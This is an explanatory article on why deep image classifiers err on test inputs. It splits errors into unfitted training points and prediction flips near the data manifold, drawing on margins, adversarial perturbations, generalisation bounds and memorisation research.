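# Why deep classifiers get test inputs wrong: unfitted training points and prediction flips near the data manifold

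## Classifiers, data manifolds and small perturbations

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and users then apply it to new inputs. It gets some of these wrong, which can happen in two ways. The network may never have learned to classify similar training examples correctly, or it may classify them correctly but change its answer somewhere between them and the new input. Researchers have mostly studied the two cases separately. The first belongs to the study of training and generalisation, while the second overlaps with work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, although the network's answer changes.

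Both cases need the same few definitions. Most of the examples below use CIFAR-10, a dataset often used in this literature, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including horse, deer and ship.

### From an image to a prediction

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_c) over all classes c, where z_k is the score for class k (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*).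 The prediction is the class with the highest probability. With only three classes and scores of 2 for horse, 1 for deer and −1 for ship, the probabilities would be about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, and the prediction would be horse.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. For the image above, the loss is 0.35 if it shows a horse and 1.35 if it shows a deer. The training procedure averages the loss over all the training examples and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the average rises or falls as each weight changes. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

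Training error is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies, and test error is the same share among new inputs from the same source. The horse image adds nothing to the training error because the network classifies it correctly, but its loss is still 0.35, so training goes on pushing its score up. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, and researchers say it interpolates the training data. Suppose it fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and misclassifies 500 of the 10,000 test images. Its test error is 5%, so the gap between the two errors is 5 percentage points. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) gives this gap as the practical measure of how well a network generalises. A large gap is a sign of over-fitting, where a model matches the particulars of its training examples but represents their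 source badly. Deep networks typically have far more weights than training examples, so classical theory would predict a lot of over-fitting, but Jakubovitz and colleagues note that this does not happen in practice.

### The data manifold

Almost no list of 3,072 numbers is a picture of anything, and choosing each number at random produces coloured static. But realistic images have realistic neighbours. If the light in a photograph of a horse brightens slightly, or the horse turns its head, the result is still a photograph of a horse. These two observations are the usual reasons for assuming that realistic images lie on or near a data manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The manifold's dimension is the number of independent ways to move while staying on the surface. A sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional manifold in a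 three-dimensional space, even when it is rolled up. The codimension is the dimension of the surrounding space minus that of the manifold, so it is one for the sheet and two for a thread in the same room.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 at 13 to 26, depending on a setting of the method. For ImageNet, whose larger photographs contain 150,528 numbers each, they estimated 26 to 43. If 26 is right for CIFAR-10, the codimension is 3,046. Any horse photograph would then have 26 independent on-manifold directions, which lead to other realistic photographs, and 3,046 off-manifold directions, which lead to the same horse with a faint speckle or some other pattern that does not occur in photographs.

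These figures come from the spacing of neighbours. If points are scattered evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In a solid the factor is eight, and in d dimensions it is 2 to the power d. The methods described in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) measure the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours and solve for the d that fits this rate of growth. With 26 dimensions the factor is about 67 million, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so even the nearest neighbours are not very close, which makes the estimate less accurate. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, report that estimates from distances tend to be too low and estimates from angles too high. They also built synthetic data with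 a known dimension of 70, in which the points varied in overall magnitude much as photographs vary in contrast. One version of their estimator returned 22.8 and another 66.7.

Pope and colleagues checked their method on artificial images from a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. This is decent evidence that the method copes with complicated images, but it doesn't establish that real photographs lie on a manifold. Pope and colleagues call that hypothesis controversial and say they cannot be sure it holds for any given dataset. The manifold is best treated as an idealisation whose dimension nobody can observe directly. Most arguments about on-manifold and off-manifold errors require only that the dimension be far smaller than 3,072, and all the estimates for CIFAR-10 meet that condition.

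### Boundaries, margins and the meaning of "near"

A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, even static, and so divides the input space into regions. The decision boundary is where regions of different classes meet. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the inputs at which their scores are equal. The prediction changes there only if no third class scores higher. If small changes to the horse image brought the scores for horse and deer to 1.5 each, the image would be on the boundary between those two classes.

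The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Jakubovitz and colleagues use "output margin" for the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, which is 1 for the horse. An input with a large output margin can still be close to the boundary if the scores change quickly as the input changes.

Distance depends on a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single number. One change can be smaller than another in L-infinity but larger in L2. For example, shifting all 3,072 numbers of an image by 0.01 gives a change of 0.01 in L-infinity and about 0.55 in L2, while shifting a single number by 0.5 gives a change of 0.5 in both.

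The perturbation radius ε is the largest change, measured in the chosen norm, that counts as small. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines an adversarial example for an input x as another input within ε of x for which the network's prediction is different. An input that has an adversarial example is adversarially sensitive at radius ε, meaning its margin is about ε or less.

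This definition compares two predictions without using the true class, so it also applies to inputs that the network already misclassifies. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), by contrast, the minimal perturbation is the smallest change after which some wrong class scores at least as high as the true one. A misclassified input already meets that condition, so its minimal perturbation is zero. Under that definition every misclassified input counts as sensitive, so testing whether misclassified inputs are sensitive requires the first definition.

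"Near the boundary" means little without a norm and a radius, because published values of ε vary widely. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists 0.005 in L-infinity as typical for a subset of ImageNet, whereas *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) tests L2 radii of up to 11 on tasks built from handwritten digits. Much of this 2,200-fold difference comes from the choice of norm, since a change of 0.005 in each of 150,528 numbers has an L2 length of 1.9.

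One way to judge a radius is to compare it with the distance between images of different classes. Yang and colleagues measured that distance in four datasets, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy training images. The datasets included MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Typical ε (L-infinity) | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class (L-infinity) |
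|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031 is about eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and the closest pair of differently labelled images is seven times that far apart. Yang and colleagues prove that when classes lie at least 2ε apart, some classifier exists that labels every point in them correctly and gives the same prediction everywhere within ε of each point. If a trained network is sensitive at these radii, the cause is not that the classes are too close together.

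### How a gradient finds a perturbation

Training computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The same calculation gives the slope with respect to each number in the input, so an attacker can hold the weights fixed and change the input to increase the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step: it adds ε to every number whose slope is positive and subtracts ε from every number whose slope is negative. A small ε can be enough because the effects of the shifts add up. In the earlier horse image, horse leads deer by 1. If each of the image's 3,072 numbers affects this lead with a slope of 0.01 or −0.01, shifting one number by 0.033 changes the lead by 0.00033. If all 3,072 shifts reduce the lead, it falls by 1.01 and the prediction becomes deer. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the lead typically changes by about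 0.02. Real networks are not linear, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that they are close enough to linear near typical images for the method to work, and that it takes very strong random noise to change most predictions. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces a well-known demonstration in which a step of 0.007 produces an image that a network labels "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

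Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Some look for the worst loss within a fixed ε, and others for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. A successful attack of either kind gives an upper bound on the margin. If a perturbation of size 0.04 changes the prediction, the boundary is at most 0.04 away, but it may be closer in a direction the attack didn't search. A failed attack proves nothing about the margin. Burfitt and colleagues found that after long training, the gradient at points far from the boundary was often so small that it came out as exactly zero, so the one-step method had no direction to follow.

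*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) tested how loose these bounds are by comparing a strong attack with proven minimum distances on an MNIST network of fewer than 100 hidden units. In the 38 of 90 cases where the L-infinity proof finished in time, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. These averages are close, but in many individual cases across the paper's experiments the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because the search had settled into a local minimum. For larger networks, an attack has to be compared with the best perturbation that any known attack finds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 attack implementations and scored each against the best results from the whole set. An attack that always matched the best result would score 100%, and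 none did. On CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, the top attack scored 97.6% and the fast gradient sign method 62.9%, so a margin estimated from this one-step method alone may be much too large.

A lower bound on the margin requires a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction. Programs called verifiers try to find either such a proof or a counterexample. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Verifiers therefore either compute approximate bounds or need a lot of computation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe verification as an open problem. They also had to write a rule for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding in the computer's arithmetic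 determines which side they fall on. Because verification is so difficult, most published margins for networks of practical size are upper bounds from attacks.

Suppose the network labels a test photograph of a horse as a deer, and the training set contains similar horses. The network may also label the most similar training horse as a deer. If it labels that horse correctly, every continuous path from the training photograph to the test photograph crosses the decision boundary, at a point that may be within ε of the test photograph or far from it. A network that misclassifies a test input may therefore have failed on the training data, or between the training data and that input.

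## Splitting test errors by the nearest training point

Suppose the network misclassifies a test input x of class y. Let x̂ be the closest correctly labeled training input of class y, and let r be its distance from x. If the network also misclassifies x̂, the error at x is an unfitted-point error. If it classifies x̂ correctly, the error is a flip error, because the prediction changes from y to another class somewhere between x̂ and x. Telling the two apart requires the true label of x, a distance measure and the network's prediction at x̂, but no adversarial attack or margin estimate.

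### What each case implies about the margin

In a flip error, the straight line from x̂ to x crosses the decision boundary at a point no more than r from x, so x has a margin of at most r. The limit is tighter if x̂ also has a margin. The classifier predicts y everywhere within the margin of x̂ and the wrong class everywhere within the margin of x. These two neighbourhoods cannot overlap, so the two margins add up to at most r. If a misclassified test horse lies 0.3 from its nearest training horse, and the training horse has a margin of 0.1, the test horse has a margin of at most 0.2.

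Therefore, an error with a margin above r must be an unfitted-point error, and a network that fits all the correct labels makes only flip errors, each within its own r of the boundary.

The converse is false, because an unfitted-point error can also have a margin below r. This happens, for example, if x and x̂ both lie in a thin sliver of the input space that the network labels "deer". If the sliver is 0.02 wide, both horses have margins of 0.01 or less, however far apart they are along it.

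### A graded version

The probability that the network gives the correct class, p(y|x), allows a version of the split without a sharp line between fitted and unfitted points. Adding and subtracting p(y|x̂) gives

1 − p(y|x) = [1 − p(y|x̂)] + [p(y|x̂) − p(y|x)].

The left side is the probability that the network gives to wrong classes at x. On the right, 1 − p(y|x̂) is the fitting deficit, the probability that the network still gives to wrong classes at x̂ after training. The rest is the drop in the correct class's probability from x̂ to x. If p has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that its value never changes by more than K times the distance moved, this drop is at most K·r.

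Suppose the fitting deficit averages 0.03, K is 0.5 and r averages 0.2. The wrong classes together then get an average probability of at most 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.13. A classifier that drew its answer at random from these probabilities would therefore be wrong at most 13% of the time. A classifier that picks the most probable class is wrong only when the correct class has a probability of one half or less, so its error rate is at most twice that bound, or 26%.

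With the same numbers, a test input 0.2 away from a training point with probability 0.97 still has a probability of at least 0.87 for the correct class, so the prediction is right. The prediction can flip only at a distance of at least 0.94 from such a training point. Any errors must therefore come from inputs much farther from the training data than average, or from training points with much larger deficits. The average deficit does not distinguish these possibilities, because it is 0.03 both when every training point has a probability of 0.97, and so is fitted, and when 3% of the points have a probability of zero and the rest have a probability of one.

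The fitting deficit and K are not independent. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a classifier with zero training error must have a large Lipschitz constant wherever two training points of different classes are very close together. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair that Yang and colleagues found is 0.212 apart in L-infinity. To give each image its own class with probability 1, the network needs a K of at least 1/0.212, or about 4.7. K·r then reaches 1 at a distance of 0.212, and the bound is useless beyond that. If K is held at 0.5 instead, the fitting deficits of the two images must average at least 0.447.

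K also describes only the steepest place in the input space, and most places may be much flatter. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, give an example from regression, where the target is a number instead of a class. They fitted a network with 16 hidden units to 1,000 noisy observations of a curve that oscillates rapidly near zero and slowly elsewhere. The network followed the slow part and smoothed out the rapid oscillations, so most of its error lay in the first fifth of the range. Its slope stayed low there because it did not fit the training points. When they instead fitted a small network to the five observations nearest each query, the median squared error fell from 0.023 to 0.003.

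### How the distance depends on the amount of data

More training data makes r smaller, but slowly. Banerjee and Sarkar use the standard result that, for n points spread over a manifold of dimension d, the distance to the k-th nearest point shrinks in proportion to (k/n)^(1/d). Here d is the manifold's dimension, not the 3,072 of the surrounding space. Halving r therefore takes 2^d times as much data. If d is 10, that is 1,024 times as much, and ten times the data would reduce r by only 21%.

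At the lower estimate of 13 dimensions for CIFAR-10, halving r would take about 410 million training images instead of 50,000. At 26 dimensions, it would take 3.4 trillion. So if a dataset ten times as large sharply reduces the test error, shorter distances can hardly be the main reason. The network must have learned a function that changes less between the training points and the test inputs, or one that fits the training points better.

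Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, use the graded split to predict error rates. They mainly study step-by-step reasoning in language models, which they treat as a series of classification problems, but their derivation applies to classifiers generally. They assume that the network fits every training point perfectly, so the fitting deficit is zero and the expected error is at most K times the average r.

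With m classes and D training examples, each class has D/m examples, and Nadgir and colleagues take the spacing between them to be proportional to (D/m)^(−1/d). The other factor, K, grows with m because more classes have to fit into the same space. The gaps between m class regions can be no wider than about m^(−1/d), and within a gap the probability of a class has to fall from nearly one to nearly zero, so K must grow at least as fast as m^(1/d). If it grows no faster than that, the bound on the error is proportional to m^(2/d)·D^(−1/d), or (m²/D)^(1/d). A problem with twice as many classes therefore needs four times the data to keep the same bound, whatever the dimension.

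Nadgir and colleagues tested the dependence on m with CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. They merged or split these groups into different numbers of equally large classes and fine-tuned a small pre-trained vision transformer on each version. The test error followed the curve 0.036·m^0.31 + 0.02, which gives about 11% for 20 classes. Setting 2/d equal to 0.31 gives a dimension of 6.45, which they call close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5, although it lies below that range. When they merged the 100 classes at random, the error stayed roughly constant. They explain this by their assumption that each class occupies one continuous region, which a class that combines trucks and tulips, for example, does not.

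The fit to the curve is decent evidence that error grows as a power of the number of classes, but the exponent is less certain. The derivation assumes that each class keeps the same volume as m grows. In the CIFAR-100 test, the images stay the same and only their grouping changes, so each class gets smaller as the number of classes rises, and the spacing within it should hardly change. Error would then grow only through K, with an exponent of 1/d, and the fitted exponent of 0.31 would imply a dimension of about 3.2. In a second experiment, on synthetic data of known dimension, curves with the exponent 2/d fit the errors well. This supports the original derivation, though each curve also had two free constants. Both experiments varied the number of classes, not the amount of data, so they do not test the factor D^(−1/d).

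### A theorem with the same two terms

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved a bound that resembles the graded split but adds a term for places where training data are scarce. They divide the space of labelled examples into N cells before seeing the training set. The label is part of the example, so a cell can be restricted to one class. A learning algorithm is robust with tolerance τ if, whenever a training example shares a cell with any other example, the losses on the two differ by at most τ. (Xu and Mannor write K and ε for N and τ.) If there are n training examples and no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

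expected test loss ≤ training loss + τ + M·√((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The training loss corresponds to the fitting deficit, and τ corresponds to the drop between neighbours. If the loss has Lipschitz constant c and every cell is at most γ across, then τ is at most cγ, a bound much like K·r. The square root accounts for the differences between each cell's share of the training examples and its true probability. The proof shows that these differences add up to no more than the square root, except with probability δ.

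In one of their examples, every training input has a margin of at least γ, the cells are no more than γ across, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A new input in the same cell as a training example then gets the same prediction, so no flips occur in those cells and τ is zero. Any further test error must come from the sampling term.

That term is the weak part of the bound. It falls below M only if N is less than about 0.72n, which is 36,000 cells for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A grid with cells 0.1 wide in each of 3,072 numbers has 10^3072. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced N with T, the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and kept N only inside a logarithm. Their version of the sampling term is

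M·[(√2 + 1)·√(T ln(2N/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2N/δ)/n].

Most cells of a fine grid contain only static, so T can be far smaller than N, and Kawaguchi and colleagues found that it was in all the image datasets they examined. But the logarithm is still about 7,079 for the grid above when δ is 0.01, so with 50,000 examples the term exceeds M even if every photograph falls into a single cell. Coarser cells avoid this. With three random projections of each image, Kawaguchi and colleagues needed only 100 cells, of which fewer than 30 contained training data. They count this case as an improvement too, but with 29 occupied cells and 60,000 examples their term is about 0.18M, compared with 0.05M for Xu and Mannor's. Kawaguchi and colleagues' result helps when N is enormous and T is small. Very coarse cells also group dissimilar images together, which tends to raise τ.

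A further problem is that both bounds take τ from the worst cell. If each error has a loss of 1, a single flip in an occupied cell makes τ equal to 1. The bound is then at least 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, prove that this happens even to the best possible classifier if the classes overlap. They also computed Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound for 20 networks trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 cells centred on randomly chosen validation images, and obtained values from 1.34 to 1.53. When they replaced the worst difference with the average difference inside the cells, the bounds fell to between 0.55 and 0.92. The networks' actual error rates were 16% to 30%. The averages came from 50,000 validation images, so these bounds don't predict error from the training set alone.

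Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, drop τ and use a term for how unevenly the data spread over the cells. This gave bounds below 1 for all 30 ImageNet networks they tried, the largest with 600 million parameters. For one large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, the bound was 0.3. But the computable version leaves out the network's behaviour in each cell, so it cannot separate flips from unfitted points. Than and Phan recommend it for certifying a model, not for understanding why it generalises.

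### Other ways to divide the error

Test error is usually divided into training error and the gap between training and test error, which may not match the division into unfitted points and flips. Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of 50,000 training images and 7% of 10,000 test images. The 1,000 misclassified training images could be the nearest same-class neighbours of 50 of the 700 test errors, or of 500, so unfitted points could account for 0.5 percentage points of the test error or for 5, rather than 2. The network may also be right about a test image and wrong about its nearest neighbour. The two divisions are sure to agree only when the training error is zero and all the labels are correct, since the whole test error is then gap under one division and flips under the other.

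Work on adversarial examples divides errors differently. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) defines the robust error as the share of inputs for which some perturbation within ε, including no perturbation at all, produces a wrong answer. This is the sum of the natural error, or ordinary error rate, and the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Unfitted-point errors and flip errors both belong to the natural error, so this division cannot show whether the network's mistakes are themselves sensitive to small perturbations.

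An example from the same paper shows that a classifier with no natural error can still be sensitive to small perturbations at every input. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the two classes alternate in stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has a natural error of zero, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, but its boundary error is zero because it has no decision boundary and no perturbation changes its answer. When its mistakes are classified by the nearest training point, they are all unfitted-point errors, because it also misclassifies every negative training example.

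Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, on this division. It adds a penalty to the usual loss when predictions within ε of a training input differ from the prediction at that input, which pushes the boundary away from the training data. The penalty acts only within ε of training inputs, and a test input may be much farther away. Yang and colleagues found that TRADES and two other methods gave the smoothest and most robust networks in their comparison, but these networks also had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods.

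The balance between natural error and boundary error depends on the amount of data. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) derives exact formulas for linear classifiers in the limit of many dimensions and many examples. Without label noise, the natural error is the angle between the learned direction and the true one divided by 180 degrees, so it falls from 50% at a right angle to zero at perfect alignment. If the attack can shift the classifier's score by half a standard deviation, the boundary error rises from 19% to 38% over the same range. It rises because it counts only correct predictions, so inputs close to the boundary move from the natural error into the boundary error as the classifier improves. Most of the robust error is therefore ordinary misclassification when data is scarce and sensitivity in correctly classified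 inputs when data is plentiful.

A network can have no test errors of either kind and still be sensitive almost everywhere. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which the sign of one input coordinate always gives the label, so a simple linear classifier reaches 100% test accuracy. Each problem also has a classifier that is perfectly accurate under attack, but no learning algorithm can find such classifiers reliably. The paper proves that any algorithm's accuracy under attack, averaged over the family, stays below 51%.

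### Weak points of the split

The choice of metric can change an error's type. Suppose a misclassified test horse has two candidates for its nearest training horse. Photograph A differs from it by 0.05 in all 3,072 numbers, and photograph B by 0.6 in only ten of them. In L-infinity the distances are 0.05 and 0.6, so A is nearer. In L2 they are about 2.8 and 1.9, so B is nearer. If the network fits A but not B, the same mistake is a flip error in L-infinity and an unfitted-point error in L2. The limit on the margin of a flip error holds in either norm, as long as r and the margin are both measured in that norm. If a network fits every correct label, all its errors are flip errors in any metric.

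A more serious limitation is that r is usually much larger than the perturbations that count as small. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images of different classes, which give a lower bound on r only when the training image closest to a test image belongs to another class. For CIFAR-10, r is then at least 0.220 in L-infinity, against a usual ε of 0.031. There is little reason to expect images of the same class to be much closer in general, since two horses in different poses against different backgrounds differ in nearly every pixel. A flip error always has a decision boundary within r, but it is not necessarily adversarially sensitive at ε.

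A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, shows that the difference is real. It fits every training label, so if those labels are correct, it makes only flip errors. In a two-class problem, a misclassified input might be 0.3 from the nearest training point of the wrong class and 0.5 from the nearest one of its own. A perturbation of size t changes each distance by at most t, so the prediction cannot change until t reaches 0.1. This flip error therefore has a margin more than three times 0.031. In a deep network, the boundary may be much closer than the line from x̂ to x suggests, because the shortest way to it may lead off the manifold, in a direction that cannot be found by comparing pairs of photographs.

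Finally, the nearest training point may not have caused the error. Every training example adjusts the same weights, so a photograph far from x may have influenced the prediction at x more than x̂ did, and a mislabelled photograph nearby may have moved the decision boundary.

The ImageNet results of Than and colleagues allow a rough check on whether errors on nearby training images help predict errors on new ones. Their figures for ResNet18 imply that it misclassified 21.2% of the training images and, weighting the cells by their number of training images, 31.0% of the validation images. If errors on training and validation images in the same cell were unrelated, the network would classify exactly one image correctly in 39.1% of training-validation pairs. The measured average within cells was 39.0%. For a Swin transformer, the most accurate of the 20 networks, the expected and measured figures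 are both 20.6%. The cells were coarse, with about 128 training images each, and the nearest image may be more informative. At this scale, whether a network had fitted the nearby training images was almost no guide to whether it would classify a new image correctly.

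## When the network does not fit its training points

An unfitted-point error requires a training image that the network gets wrong, and large networks can usually fit all their training images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random class and trained standard networks on the result. One network with 1.6 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy, with the same settings and only a modest increase in training time. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth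 of the number in their network.

Some networks, however, do not fit all their training points. The network may be too small, training may stop too early or use each example only once, or regularisation may prevent a full fit.

### How each cause looks in the training curves

If a network is too small, its training accuracy levels off below 100%. Longer training doesn't help, but a wider network does better. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured capacity by giving every image a random second label and adding an output layer to predict it from the features the network had learned for its ordinary task. On CIFAR-100, the features of narrow networks were enough to predict only some of the random labels, while those of wide networks were enough to predict all of them. Random labels make a good test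 of capacity because no simple rule fits them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that networks would have a high training error on random labels if they could express only simple functions.

A plateau in training accuracy does not by itself prove that a network has run out of capacity. When Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, its training accuracy stopped rising at about 93%, and they suggest limited capacity as the reason. Regularisation is at least as likely an explanation, because they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In another of their experiments, strong weight decay cut the accuracy on deliberately mislabelled training images to almost zero.

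In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues describe a plateau with another cause. They trained a standard network to find tumours in infrared images of prostate tissue, and it reached 87.6% accuracy in training and 76.4% in testing. When they averaged each image into a single spectrum and retrained, test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point and training accuracy by about five. The network had learned a simple rule based on overall colour and left much of its capacity unused, so a larger network would probably not have helped.

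When training stops early, the training loss is still falling. Becker and colleagues trained their transformer for 90 epochs (passes through the training set). Training and test accuracy rose together until about epoch 20 and then separated. Accuracy on random labels began to climb shortly before that point. A network stopped at epoch 20 would have learned mostly what the images of a class have in common. Stopping early can improve test accuracy or make no difference. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet run without regularisers, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% and ended at 59.80%, but on CIFAR-10 they saw no potential benefit from stopping early.

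Regularisation covers any measure that discourages a network from matching its training data too closely. Besides weight decay and dropout, the usual one for images is augmentation, which crops or recolours each picture differently every time the network sees it. The training loss then levels off above zero and the gap to the test loss narrows. Zhang and colleagues trained one architecture on ImageNet with several combinations:

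| Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Weight decay | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| Augmentation | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |

The most accurate of these networks leaves about 100,000 of the 1.28 million training images unfitted, while the one that fits nearly all of them misclassifies 40% of the test images. The unfitted images don't explain the whole gain, because adding dropout and weight decay to augmentation raised test accuracy by almost five points and left training accuracy practically unchanged. These regularisers don't prevent memorisation either, since the network still fitted 91.18% of a million random labels with both switched on. Training methods that push the decision boundary away from the training data, such as TRADES, can also leave points unfitted.

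In single-pass training, the network trains on each example only once. The training loss is computed before the network adjusts to the example, so it estimates the test loss, and the two curves coincide. Because each example produces only one small adjustment, the network may still misclassify its training examples almost as often as new ones.

### What matters for recent models

On small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, a standard network trained for many epochs fits every training point, and the causes above matter only if someone introduces them deliberately. On ImageNet, regularisation is the main cause. For models trained on images and captions from the web, the number of passes over the data becomes important. *VL-JEPA* (2025), a vision-language model, processed 2 billion image samples in the first stage of training. A 200-epoch run on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 processes only 10 million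 samples, but it uses each image 200 times.

The size of the dataset determines whether further training improves a model's performance on new images or mostly on the images it was trained on. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports training curves for models that learn to match pictures with captions. With the largest image network and the CC3M dataset, the training loss kept falling, but validation accuracy stalled or declined after 20 epochs. On the larger CC12M dataset, both were still improving when training ended.

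Language models were long trained with close to a single pass through their data, but this is changing because computing power has grown faster than the supply of text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeating text unchanged stops helping early and then does harm. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a token, or word fragment, seen in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after roughly four to ten epochs, depending on how much training the model received per weight. With a fixed text collection, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion.

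These counts come from next-word prediction and may not apply to image classifiers. But if large vision models follow the same trend, they will fit more of their training points, and a larger share of their errors will be prediction flips.

### The price of leaving rare examples unfitted

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that good test accuracy can require fitting labels that the rest of the training data does not support. He treats each class as a mixture of types. Birds, for example, come in many species, photographed from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few types are common and many are rare, so any training set contains examples that are the only one of their type, which Feldman calls singletons.

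Suppose a training set of 50,000 images has ten classes, one of them birds. Among the 5,000 birds are 1,000 singletons, each the only training example of its type, and each type makes up one in 50,000 of all images. Together, these types account for 2% of all images, or about 200 in a test set of 10,000. A network that fits the singletons, and therefore recognises their types, gets those 200 right. If it instead leaves the singletons unfitted and labels every image of their types "aeroplane", its test error is two percentage points higher. Some error remains either way. About as many types of this frequency are missing from the training set as appear in it once, so another 2% of test images belong to types the network has never seen.

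If the training set had another 1,000 singletons from types a thousand times rarer, fitting all of them would raise test accuracy by 0.002 percentage points, or a fifth of one test image. A network might ignore this second group if it could tell the two apart, but it can't infer how common a type is from a single picture. It therefore has to fit both groups to keep the gain from the first.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on this. For any learning method,

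expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + q·U,

where U is the expected number of singletons that the trained network gets wrong, and q is the average frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. (Feldman writes τ₁ for q.) If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type and n is the number of training examples, then

q = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

In the example, half the singletons come from types with frequency 1/n and half from types with frequency near zero, so q is about 0.5/n. Leaving all 2,000 unfitted adds 2,000 × 0.5/50,000 to the error, which is again 2%.

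Feldman computes q for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common type has frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, q is 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are singletons. A method that guesses at random among ten classes on the singletons gets 90% of them wrong, so its excess error is 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points. The best possible method has an error of about 15%.

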